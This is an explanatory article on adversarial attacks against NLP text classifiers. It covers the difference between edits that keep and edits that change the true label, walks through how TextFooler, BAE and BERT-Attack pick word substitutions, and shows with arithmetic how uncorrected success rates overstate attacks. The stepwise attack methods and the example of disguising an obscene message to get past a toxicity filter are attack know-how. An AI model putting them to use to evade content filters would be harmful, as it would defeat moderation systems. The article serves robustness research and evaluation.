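# Label-changing and label-preserving adversarial text examples, and how attack success is overcounted

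## What is an adversarial text example, and when has its label changed?

Text classification sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier takes a film or restaurant review and returns "positive" or "negative". A toxicity classifier takes a comment, such as one from a Wikipedia discussion page, and returns "toxic" or "non-toxic". An entailment, or natural language inference, classifier takes a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, describe its three classes: "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if the premise does not determine whether it is true.

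*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as an input that an attacker has designed "to cause the model to make a mistake". Most work on text uses a narrower method, in which the attacker takes a text that the classifier classifies correctly, changes a few words or letters, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The model under attack is called the victim classifier.

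If the edit also changes the correct answer, the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.

### Why images are a poor guide

The idea came to text from computer vision, where this difficulty hardly arises. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) retells the standard example, in which noise too faint to see is added to a picture of a panda and an image classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a quick way to compute such noise. The method finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the classifier's error, then shifts every value by the same small amount ε in that direction. In the paper's demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. An ordinary digital image already discards differences below 1/255 of its range, so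 a classifier should not react to shifts that small. But the shifts add up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, they can move the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds only if the model's output differs from the image's true label, but the true label of a newly made image is unknown until people have looked at it. Limiting the size of the change lets researchers assume that the original label still applies, so a slightly altered picture of a panda is still labeled a panda. *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) explicitly gives this as the purpose of the limit.

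Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that readers will generally notice even one altered word or character in a text. There is also no standard measure of distance between sentences comparable to those for pixels. Even a small edit can change the meaning greatly. Their example is "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, hold that most edits to a sentence change its meaning somewhat, so they gave up on building attacks by paraphrasing.

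Xu and colleagues point out that images that look similar usually have the same label, but similar texts may not, since the single word "not" can reverse a review. Without a check on the label, attacking a sentiment classifier is trivial, because a program can flip the classifier's answer just by replacing "amazing" with "awful". The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says that edits should not change the "should-be" output, and finds that few of the attacks it reviews had taken this into account.

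### Four outcomes of one edit

Let x be the original text and y its true label, meaning the class that competent human readers would give it. Let x′ be the edited text and y′ its true label, judged on the edited wording. The victim classifier f predicts f(x) for the original text and f(x′) for the edited text. An edited text is label-preserving if y′ = y and label-changing if y′ ≠ y.

Attacks normally start from texts that the victim model classifies correctly, so f(x) = y. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a recent decision model called Jev, similarly attacks only correctly answered questions. Classic small edits to a text barely affect Jev, so the word swaps discussed here are mostly relevant to older classifiers, but the logic of scoring them still holds.

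*Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a review places a film among an actor's "best screen work" and the victim model correctly predicts "positive". Replacing "best" with either "top" or "worst" changes the prediction to "negative". The table shows these two outcomes and the two that would have followed if the model had still predicted "positive".

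| True label | Victim's prediction | Edit and prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (y′ = y) | Kept (f(x′) = f(x)) | "top", still "positive" | Victim right; the attack has failed |
| Kept (y′ = y) | Changed (f(x′) ≠ f(x)) | "top", now "negative" | Victim wrong; the attack has succeeded |
| Changed (y′ ≠ y) | Changed (f(x′) ≠ f(x)) | "worst", now "negative" | Victim right; the attack has failed |
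| Changed (y′ ≠ y) | Kept (f(x′) = f(x)) | "worst", still "positive" | Victim wrong, but on a label-changing text (an "obstinate" example) |

An attack usually counts as successful only if the prediction changes and the label stays the same. But an attacking program observes f(x′) and has no access to y′, so it can't distinguish "top, now negative" from "worst, now negative". A raw success rate counts every changed prediction, so it includes both, even though the classifier labels the sentence with "worst" correctly.

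Zhou and colleagues use "misclassification" in two senses. In their formal condition, it means that the prediction has changed, f(x′) ≠ f(x). In their table of cases, it means that the prediction is wrong, f(x′) ≠ y′. The two senses agree when the label stays the same but can differ when it changes, so readers need to know which one is meant for label-changing examples.

In tasks with more than two classes, an edit can change both the true label and the model's prediction, and the new prediction can still be wrong. For example, an edit might turn an entailment pair into a neutral one while the victim model switches from "entailment" to "contradiction". This is a real error, but it does not count as a successful attack either, because it doesn't show that a label-preserving edit can fool the model.

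The table also assumes that y′ exists. Xu and colleagues mention that replacing "good" with "tolerable" might turn a positive sentence negative, and readers could easily disagree about the new sentence's label. In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), Wang, Wang and Yang cite work in which many machine-edited texts had either lost their original label or caused strong disagreement among human raters. An edited text is ambiguous if readers don't agree on its label, and it then belongs in none of the four rows.

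### Same label, same meaning, natural-looking text

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) treats "label preservation", the test used so far, as one of the main challenges in building adversarial text. Many papers instead require that the edited text mean the same as the original, or that it look as if a person wrote it, and they often treat all three requirements as one.

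Wang and colleagues distinguish keeping the label, a relation between y and y′, from keeping the meaning, a relation between x and x′. An edit can change what a text says without changing its label. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) changes "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet urging an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. The tweet now makes a different request, but its sentiment is the same. Swaps of this kind changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of the tests. Requiring the edited text to keep the same meaning would have excluded those cases, although they expose a real fault in the model.

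Whether the label changes depends on the task as well as the edit. Ribeiro and colleagues also change a place name in a task where the program must decide whether two questions are duplicates. Two questions about the population of England stop being duplicates when "England" is changed to "Turkey" in one of them. But replacing a word with its opposite can leave the label unchanged. Chen and colleagues give the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and the hypothesis that some outdoor activities are in order. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odder, but it still entails the hypothesis, which follows from "we should go out and have fun".

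For most tasks, an edit that preserves the meaning also preserves the label, though many label-preserving edits change the meaning. The exceptions are tasks where the label depends on how something is worded. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label.

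In some settings, however, it is better to test whether the meaning has changed. Machine translation has no fixed list of classes, so Michel and colleagues ask judges to compare x and x′ on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (essentially equal meaning, in two well-formed sentences). In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models reworded truthful and deceptive statements to shift a classifier's verdict. Readers cannot tell from the words alone whether the writer lied, so asking them to relabel the statements would do little to show whether the label had changed. The researchers instead checked whether each rewording kept the original meaning, and excluded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human attempts and none of the models' attempts.

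Whether a text sounds natural is a separate question from whether its label has changed. An automatic attack that Morris and colleagues examined turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which most readers would find odd but still take as praise. "Worst screen work" is idiomatic, but its label is reversed, and a fluency check would not catch that.

Papers differ on what makes an adversarial example valid. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) calls an example valid if people give it the same class label as the original, and treats naturalness as a further requirement. Zhou and colleagues call an example valid if its meaning stays close enough to the original, and infer that its label is then unchanged. That inference is usually safe, but a text that fails a test of meaning may still have kept its label, like the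 tweet about Canada. A figure for "invalid" examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. The confusion persists in recent work. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack that makes few queries to its victim, uses the language model GPT-4o to judge whether successes come from altered meaning.

Morris and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary in which a constraint is a yes-or-no condition on the pair (x, x′) that an edit must satisfy. They sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with an edit of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

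- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same. "A winter's day" breaks this.
- Grammaticality: the edit must not damage the grammar. "Shall I compares thee" breaks this.
- Overlap: the two strings must share most of their characters. A version that garbles "compare" and spells "summer's" as "5umm3r's" breaks this, even if a patient reader can decode it.
- Non-suspicion: the text must appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and the grammar but mixes two periods of English, which a reader may find odd.

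None of the four mentions the true label. The semantics constraint serves as a proxy for it, much as the limit on pixel changes does for images. It is a weaker proxy because a program can measure the size of a pixel change exactly but can only estimate a change of meaning.

### Who needs which demand

Which of these demands matters depends on what the edited text is for. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they have to preserve. A spammer can write anything that gets past the filter and still conveys the advertisement. Spammers often compose their messages from scratch, so there may be no original x. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will tolerate strange cropping. The researchers looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could detect, and did not find a compelling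 example.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, apply this to text. For attackers of spam and toxicity filters, they rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message, and using little computation and few queries above making small changes and writing good prose. They contrast two ways of disguising an obscene sentence about a toaster. A synonym attack from the research literature changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and lost most of the obscenity. The method they ascribe to real attackers is cruder but leaves the message clear to any reader, because it only puts a space inside the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end.

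Dyrmishi and colleagues give naturalness more weight, noting that awkward vocabulary and grammar can reveal a phishing email. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because attacks differ in how natural the text must be. Readers only need to understand an insult, but they also have to believe a phishing email. The student in Morris and colleagues' example, who tries to get a plagiarised essay past a checker, needs sound grammar too. Even Chen, Gao and colleagues grant that spam and fake news get more of the response an attacker wants when they read fluently.

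Someone building a test set instead needs the recorded answer for each item to be right. For reading comprehension, where a program answers questions about a paragraph, Jia and Liang consider an altered item valid only if a human would judge the recorded answer correct for the altered paragraph and question. Their attack adds a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph, which changes what the paragraph says but should not change the answer. The attack lowered the average score of sixteen systems of the time from 75% to 36%.

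This requirement allows the label to change. The "England" and "Turkey" pair is a good test item if the builder records it as "not duplicates". Errors arise when an automatic attack edits x into x′ and the builder keeps the old label y without checking that it still applies. The test then counts a classifier as wrong for correctly reading "worst screen work" as negative.

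## Why do automatic attacks change the true label?

People who design attacks do not want the label to change. The first requirement in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) is that human readers give the edited text the same label as the original. But a program can't consult readers while it searches, so it uses automatic similarity scores instead. Many edits that reverse the true label still score high enough to be accepted, and the search tends to select those edits.

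### TextFooler on a twelve-word review

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, needs only the victim model's predictions and confidence scores. One of its successes began with the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The victim model, an older type of neural network called an LSTM, correctly classified the review as negative. The attack works in five steps.

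1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the victim's score for the correct class falls. Suppose "negative" scores 0.90 for the full review and 0.60 without "contrived". That word's importance is then 0.30. If a deletion changes the prediction, the program also adds the rise in the other class's score. It then drops function words such as "the" and "from" from the ranking.
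2. Draw up candidates. For the highest-ranked word, the program finds the 50 words with the closest vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Apply the constraints. The program discards candidates that fall below a minimum word similarity or belong to a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the review and compares the text before and after, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into a single vector. Versions that score too low drop out.
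4. Query the victim on every version that is left.
5. Stop or continue. If any version changes the prediction, the program returns the one with the highest sentence similarity. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most reduces the score of the correct class, and goes back to step 2 with the next word.

The program replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the LSTM's prediction changed to "positive". The review is still clearly negative, so the new prediction is wrong and the attack succeeded.

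TextFooler also attacked BERT, a 2018 language model trained to predict missing words and then adapted to classify reviews. Morris and colleagues quote a case in which a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. If the new sentence still describes the film, the description is negative. But step 5 treats this case like the first one, because the program only checks whether the prediction differs from the original label.

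### Opposites have similar vectors

Step 2 assumes that words with similar vectors have similar meanings. Programs usually compute word vectors from large collections of text, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) points out that opposites appear in similar contexts too. People write "expensive" and "inexpensive" in nearly identical sentences. In GloVe, a well-known set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included both "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

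Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. The distance between two words is defined as d = 1 − cosine, and the procedure minimises the sum of three penalties:

- For each listed pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two vectors are at least at right angles.
- For each listed pair of synonyms, the penalty is d itself, so the ideal distance is zero.
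- For words that were close neighbours in the original vectors, the penalty is any increase in the distance between them. This preserves what the vectors had already captured about the vocabulary.

After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". TextFooler uses counter-fitted word vectors as a precaution against antonyms.

The precaution misses some opposites because the lists are incomplete. Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) notes that the push acts on listed pairs without regard to their relation to other words. If two opposites are not on the list and started out as neighbours, the third penalty helps to keep them together. Counter-fitting did correct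 some unlisted pairs indirectly. Of the 17 badly misjudged pairs that Mrkšić and colleagues examined, it corrected eight, five of which were on neither list. But "groom" and "bride" were still too similar afterwards, as were "dinner" and "breakfast". In an entailment task, either swap could turn a true hypothesis into a false one.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted what the candidate lists contain. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news texts and looked up the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each. On average, about 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms, 1.6 were other forms of the same word, none were antonyms, and 27 fitted none of these groups. The lack of antonyms is weak evidence that the lists contain no opposites, because Chiang and Lee identified antonyms with WordNet, a large dictionary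 database whose antonyms Mrkšić and colleagues had already used for counter-fitting. The count therefore covers mostly pairs that the method had already pushed apart, and it could miss looser opposites such as "riveting" and "baffling".

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, includes three attacks on the sentence "the acting is amateurish", which the victim model had correctly classified as negative. Two of them misspelled the last word, as "amateirish" and "aateurish", and the victim wrongly predicted "positive" with 82% and 91% confidence. The third, the Improved Genetic Algorithm (TextAttack, *Attack Recipes API*), replaces words with others that are close in vector space. It produced "the acting is enthusiastic", and the victim correctly predicted "positive" with 62% confidence. TCAB includes all three as successes, although Asthana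 and colleagues say that the third edit changed the true label.

Even a replacement that is close in meaning to the original word can change the label. In their error analysis, Jin and colleagues discuss the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running", which the premise entails. If "girl" replaces "kid" in the hypothesis, the correct answer becomes "neutral", because the child could be a boy. The same swap would rarely change the label of a film review.

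### Words that fit the sentence

Two attacks from 2020 replaced the word vectors with a masked language model, a model trained to fill in hidden words. Such a model uses the whole sentence, so its suggestions usually read more smoothly than TextFooler's. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the chosen word and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that BERT may suggest "bad" for the last word of "the food was good", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the sentiment. Once the word is hidden, nothing else in the sentence indicates whether the writer enjoyed the meal. The part-of-speech filter doesn't reject "bad", since both words are adjectives.

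*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lets BERT see the word it is replacing, which should draw its suggestions towards similar words. In the paper's example, "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were hidden. However, Li and colleagues state that the model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so they remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only when attacking sentiment classifiers.

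Among 30 suggestions from BERT, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.06 WordNet antonyms with the original word hidden (roughly one for every 17 words attacked) and 0.09 with it visible (one for every 11). Synonyms were also scarce, at fewer than one per list. About 28 or 29 of the 30 suggestions were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word, and Chiang and Lee describe them as mostly unrelated to it. Their description may be somewhat harsh, since a word can be an acceptable substitute without appearing in WordNet's synonym list.

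Attacks that take candidates straight from a dictionary can instead pick synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The attack PWWS uses WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores the senses. In "I highly recommend it", it could replace "recommend" with "urge", a synonym in the sense of pushing for something. Chiang and Lee classified 26,600 of its replacements in news texts and found that about 20% matched the sense of the original word and 75% belonged to another sense.

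### What the similarity checks let through

Because so many candidates are poor, the attacks rely heavily on the checks in step 3. The open-source toolkit TextAttack contains working versions of many published attacks, with its developers' notes on how the original code behaved. The table gives TextAttack's default settings for the three attacks.

| Attack | Candidates for each word | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity |
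|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| BAE | BERT's top 50, word hidden | None | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's top 48, word visible | None | 0.2 |

Some of these values differ from the published ones. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers concluded from the released code that it was 0.5. An earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm used 0.75, according to Morris and colleagues. TextFooler's sentence similarity threshold was also nominally 0.5, but the code mistakenly omits a division by π, which makes the check stricter. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives the equivalent cosine as 0.878. BAE's published threshold is 0.8, which TextAttack converts to 0.94 to allow for the same mistake.

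TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack sets a threshold of only 0.2, allows up to 40% of the words to be replaced, and leaves out the antonym filter that Li and colleagues describe. Anyone who runs it against a sentiment classifier is therefore using a looser attack than the one in the paper.

Even a high threshold can let large changes through. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so several small changes can add up to a large one while each passes the check. The comparison also covers only a window of 15 words around the replacement, and TextAttack's version skips it for texts shorter than the window. The creators of BAE, who kept most of TextFooler's settings, told TextAttack's developers that they had used a threshold of 0.1 for such short texts, which meant "almost always accepting the new text". At those settings, the twelve-word review about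 estranged characters would hardly have been checked.

Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-encoder check from their attack and ran it on BERT again. On SNLI, a set of entailment pairs whose sentences average eight words, removing the check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only from 4.0% to 3.6%, so the check had been blocking very little. On film reviews averaging 20 words, accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Jin and colleagues attribute the small effect on entailment pairs to the encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts.

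Longer texts have the opposite problem, because one changed word is a small part of what the encoder reads. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a review says the director de Broca has "little enthusiasm for such antique pulp", and an attack changed "little" to "much". This reversed the opinion but kept the subject, the grammar and fifteen of the sentence's sixteen words. GPT-4 gave the pair 1 out of 5 for consistency of meaning, the lowest possible score. TextFooler has a list of words it never replaces, which includes "not", "never" and "most" but omits "little" and "much".

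Other results suggest that sentence scores are poor at detecting reversals. All five attacks in Zhou and colleagues' pilot study averaged at least 94 out of 100 on BERTScore, a common similarity measure, but human judges rejected most of the examples. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested a second version of BAE that inserts words as well as replacing them. Its texts had higher similarity scores than the simple version's, but readers found them less natural and recognised the original sentiment less often. Of the four attacks Hauser and colleagues examined, BAE had the strictest sentence threshold but received the lowest human ratings for preserving meaning.

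The similarity scores are somewhat useful. Hauser and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept a replacement when its word or sentence similarity was high, and a year earlier Morris and colleagues had raised both thresholds to match human judgement. At the default settings, though, the checks let through candidates that change the label.

### Why reversals pile up among the successes

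Such candidates may still be a small minority. Most of the words Chiang and Lee counted were unrelated to the original, and an unrelated word is more likely to garble a review than to reverse its meaning. But an attack returns only the candidates that changed the victim's prediction, and an accurate classifier changes its prediction far more often when the true label has changed.

The size of this effect depends on three quantities. Let r be the share of candidate edits that change the true label. Let a be the probability that the classifier follows such an edit and gives the new, correct label. Let e be the probability that it errs on a label-preserving edit. In a two-class task, the share of apparent successes that are really label-changing is

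ra / (ra + (1 − r)e).

With illustrative values of r = 0.05, a = 0.9 and e = 0.02, 50 of 1,000 candidates change the true label, and the classifier correctly predicts the new label for 45 of them. The other 950 preserve the label, and the classifier gets 19 of them wrong. The attack therefore appears to succeed 64 times, but the classifier was right in 45 of those cases, or about 70%.

If a better classifier makes a quarter as many errors, so that e = 0.005, it still follows the same 45 reversals but errs on only about five of the label-preserving edits. The false share, meaning the share of apparent failures that are correct answers, rises to about 90%, and it continues to rise as the classifier improves.

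An attack that tries many candidates has similar measured success rates against the two classifiers. TextFooler made an average of 126 queries per film review against the LSTM. Suppose an attack tries only 50 candidates per text, that each independently has the probabilities above, and that one changed prediction is enough. The attack then "succeeds" on 96% of texts with the first classifier and 92% with the better one. Even with a classifier that never errs on a label-preserving edit (e = 0), it would "succeed" on 90%, and all of these successes would be false.

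Better constraints help by lowering r. The next table gives the false share for two values of r and e, with a still at 0.9.

| Candidates that change the label | Classifier errs on 2% of label-preserving edits | Classifier errs on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 90% |
| 1% | 31% | 65% |

Even when only one candidate in a hundred changes the label, most of the apparent successes against the better classifier are false.

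Real attacks do not draw candidates at random, and several of their features probably make label changes more likely. Step 1 directs the search to the words that influence the prediction most. In a review, these are often the words that carry the opinion, where a bad replacement is most likely to change the label. When no candidate changes the prediction, step 5 keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the original class, which can favour words that weaken the praise or criticism. Hauser and colleagues also found that all the attacks they studied tended to choose replacements with low word similarity. When several candidates change the prediction, TextFooler reduces the risk by choosing the most similar one, but only to the extent that its sentence similarity score is higher for synonyms than for words that reverse the meaning.

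The effect is also much smaller for a fragile classifier. If the victim errs on 20% of label-preserving edits, and r and a are still 0.05 and 0.9, only about 19% of the apparent successes are false. A high raw success rate alone therefore does not show whether a classifier fails constantly or hardly ever.

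## How much does an uncorrected count overstate success?

People have to read the edited texts to tell those two cases apart. Once they have judged which of an attack's successes are valid, simple arithmetic gives corrected figures for both the attack and the model it targets.

### From 1,000 reviews to a corrected rate

Suppose a test set has N texts, and the victim model classifies n of them correctly before the attack. The attack changes the model's prediction on s of those n. Readers then check the s edited texts and find that v meet a stated criterion, such as keeping their original true label.

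- Raw success rate = s / n
- Validity rate = v / s
- Corrected success rate = v / n, which is the raw success rate times the validity rate

Many papers also report accuracy under attack, which Morris and colleagues define as the victim model's accuracy after every successful edit has replaced its original. This is (n − s) / N without a correction and (n − v) / N with one.

Suppose a victim model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 film reviews. An attack changes its prediction on 810 of those 900, and readers find that 324 of the 810 edited reviews (40%) still have their original label.

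| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 810 | 324 |
| Success rate | 90% | 36% |
| Victim's accuracy under attack | 9% | 57.6% |

The other 486 reviews changed sentiment, and the victim's prediction changed with them. The victim was therefore right about 576 of the 1,000 reviews, counting those 486 and the 90 that the attack failed to shift.

This reading holds only if there are two classes and the test checks the label. Otherwise, the victim model may have misclassified some of the rejected texts. The corrected accuracy is then only the accuracy the model would have if every invalid edit counted as a failed attack and left the original text in place.

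Reading 810 reviews is slow, so researchers usually check a random sample. If 40 out of 100 sampled reviews pass, sampling error alone leaves the validity rate uncertain by about ten points either way. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 27% to 45%, and the victim's accuracy from 50% to 65%. A sample of this size is enough to rule out a success rate of 90%, but not to rank two attacks that differ by a few points.

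### Five attacks change places

In a pilot study, Zhou and colleagues applied this kind of correction to five attacks. Three of them, BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, appeared above. F-Alzantot is a faster version of the early genetic-algorithm attack, and A2T has an unusually long list of constraints. The validity rate in the last column is the corrected rate divided by the raw rate.

| Attack | Raw success rate | Corrected success rate, human judges | Validity rate |
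|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 12% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 18% |
| F-Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% | 31% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 33% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 56% |

The correction reverses the ranking of the attacks. BAE falls from the highest success rate to the lowest, and A2T rises from lowest to highest. Choosing an attack by its raw success rate would therefore mean choosing BAE, which produced the fewest valid examples.

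Part of the reversal is uncertain. PWWS leads F-Alzantot by only 0.2 points, and F-Alzantot led by six when GPT-4 was the judge. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many texts the judges read, so we can't calculate the margin of error. The large differences are more convincing, since GPT-4's judgments also put A2T first and BAE last, with TextFooler just above BAE.

The paper is also inconsistent about its corrected figures. The table's caption calls them validity rates, but the paper's later definitions make them success rates after invalid examples are removed. The difference hardly matters for BAE, because almost every attack succeeded. For A2T, 45% of the successes were valid if the caption is right, and 56% if the definitions are. The paper's headline figure of "up to 87.9%" invalid examples is BAE's raw success rate minus its corrected rate. The invalid share of BAE's successes is slightly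 higher, at 88.3%.

The judges were five of the paper's authors, working independently. They saw each original beside its edited version, with the changed words marked, and rated how similar the two were in meaning, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). They were not asked whether a review was positive or negative, so the pilot tested whether edits preserved meaning, which is a stricter test than whether they preserved the label.

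Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people one text at a time and asked for its sentiment, and 85.9% of the answers for TextFooler's examples matched the original label. In the pilot, only 18% of TextFooler's successes passed. The texts and victim models were different, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the pilot does not show that the classifier was right about the other 82%.

The corrected success rate also depends on the pass mark for the test of meaning, which Zhou and colleagues do not give for the pilot. Elsewhere in the paper, they score examples with a small language model trained for the purpose. TextFooler's raw success rate against BERT on film reviews was 93.9%. The corrected rate was 50.3% with a pass mark of 2 out of 5 and 16.0% with a pass mark of 3.

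### Real success before and since

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, made much the same correction two years earlier and called the result the "real ASR" (attack success rate). (The human-checked benchmark Adversarial GLUE has a related "curated" success rate.) For each combination of attack and dataset, five fluent English speakers rated whether the two texts in each of up to 100 pairs had a similar meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), ignoring typos and bad grammar. A pair passed if its average score was at least 2.5.

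The next table gives the results for TextFooler with its usual sentence encoder. The attacked models were versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The middle column is the number of passes out of 100, calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Raw success rate | Pairs that passed | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 96.4% | 43 | 41.5% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 39 | 27.0% |
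| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27 | 20.4% |
| Yelp business reviews | 90.5% | 8 | 7.2% |

The Yelp classifier looks far more fragile than either tweet classifier by raw success rate, but it looks the most robust of the four by real success rate. The abstract says that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but the Yelp result implies 92%.

If anything, the wording of the question favoured the attack. Morris and colleagues had warned that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even when the meaning has changed. They recommended asking instead whether the meaning is preserved.

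Yelp reviews are much longer than the other texts, and TextFooler replaced about a tenth of their words, so each edited review contained many replacements. A calculation by Hauser and colleagues suggests that a text is less likely to be valid the more replacements it contains. They had people judge single replacements, then estimated the validity of whole texts by assuming that one unacceptable replacement makes a text invalid. If each replacement is acceptable with probability w, independently of the others, a text with i replacements is valid with probability wⁱ. An attack's validity rate is the average of wⁱ over the texts it edits.

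For TextFooler, people accepted 24% of replacements when they saw the surrounding words. At that rate, a text with one replacement would be valid 24% of the time, a text with two about 6%, and a text with three about 1%. Hauser and colleagues put the attack's overall validity rate at around 4%. This is a severe but defensible estimate of how often meaning is preserved. It is weak evidence of how often labels are preserved, because a long, angry review can still be angry after several bad replacements.

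The same gap appears when modern language models do the rewriting. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether a passage of evidence refutes a claim. GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B rewrote false claims so that the checking model would no longer refute them. One claim said the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, but the evidence gave 2007. Mistral-7B changed the year to 2007, and the checking model stopped refuting the claim. A raw count recorded this as a successful attack, although the rewrite had only corrected the error.

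Cen and colleagues counted a success only if an automatic procedure judged that the original false claim could still be recovered from the new wording. In one style of attack, which builds more complex claims, Mistral-7B had a raw success rate of 90.0% against a BERT checker and GPT-4.1 had 57.1%. The correction reversed their order, with Mistral-7B falling to 15.1% and GPT-4.1 to 51.7%. The largest drop came from an attack that removes or weakens details. Against a checker built on the language model Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B's success rate fell from 78.4% (294 claims) to 0.27% (one claim).

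Published work still often leaves the correction out. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, reports success rates with only an automatic check of meaning, and acknowledges that it needs a study with human readers. *LBA* includes a human study, in which ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 edited texts for each attack and dataset, and reports the result as their average accuracy. Multiplying that accuracy by the raw success rate would give a corrected rate if the volunteers made no mistakes.

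### Readers mislabel untouched texts too

Some of what looks like damage from an attack is ordinary human error. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the recorded label to 88.78% of unedited reviews and 71.86% of reviews altered by the nine attacks combined. The attacks therefore don't account for all of the 28% of altered reviews that didn't get the recorded label.

In a two-class task the adjustment is straightforward. Let p be the true share of edited texts that keep their label, and let q be the probability that a reader picks the wrong class. A reader's answer matches the original label in two situations: the text has kept its label and the reader is right, or the label has changed and the reader is wrong. The observed agreement A is therefore

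A = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

and solving for p gives

p = (A − q) / (1 − 2q).

With q = 0.1122 from the untouched reviews, the survey's figures change as follows.

| | Observed agreement | Estimated share that kept the label |
|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 78% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% |

The adjustment lowers TextFooler's estimated share of changed labels to almost zero but barely lowers BAE's, which is near 50%. When about half the labels have changed, errors in the two directions nearly cancel, so the formula has little effect.

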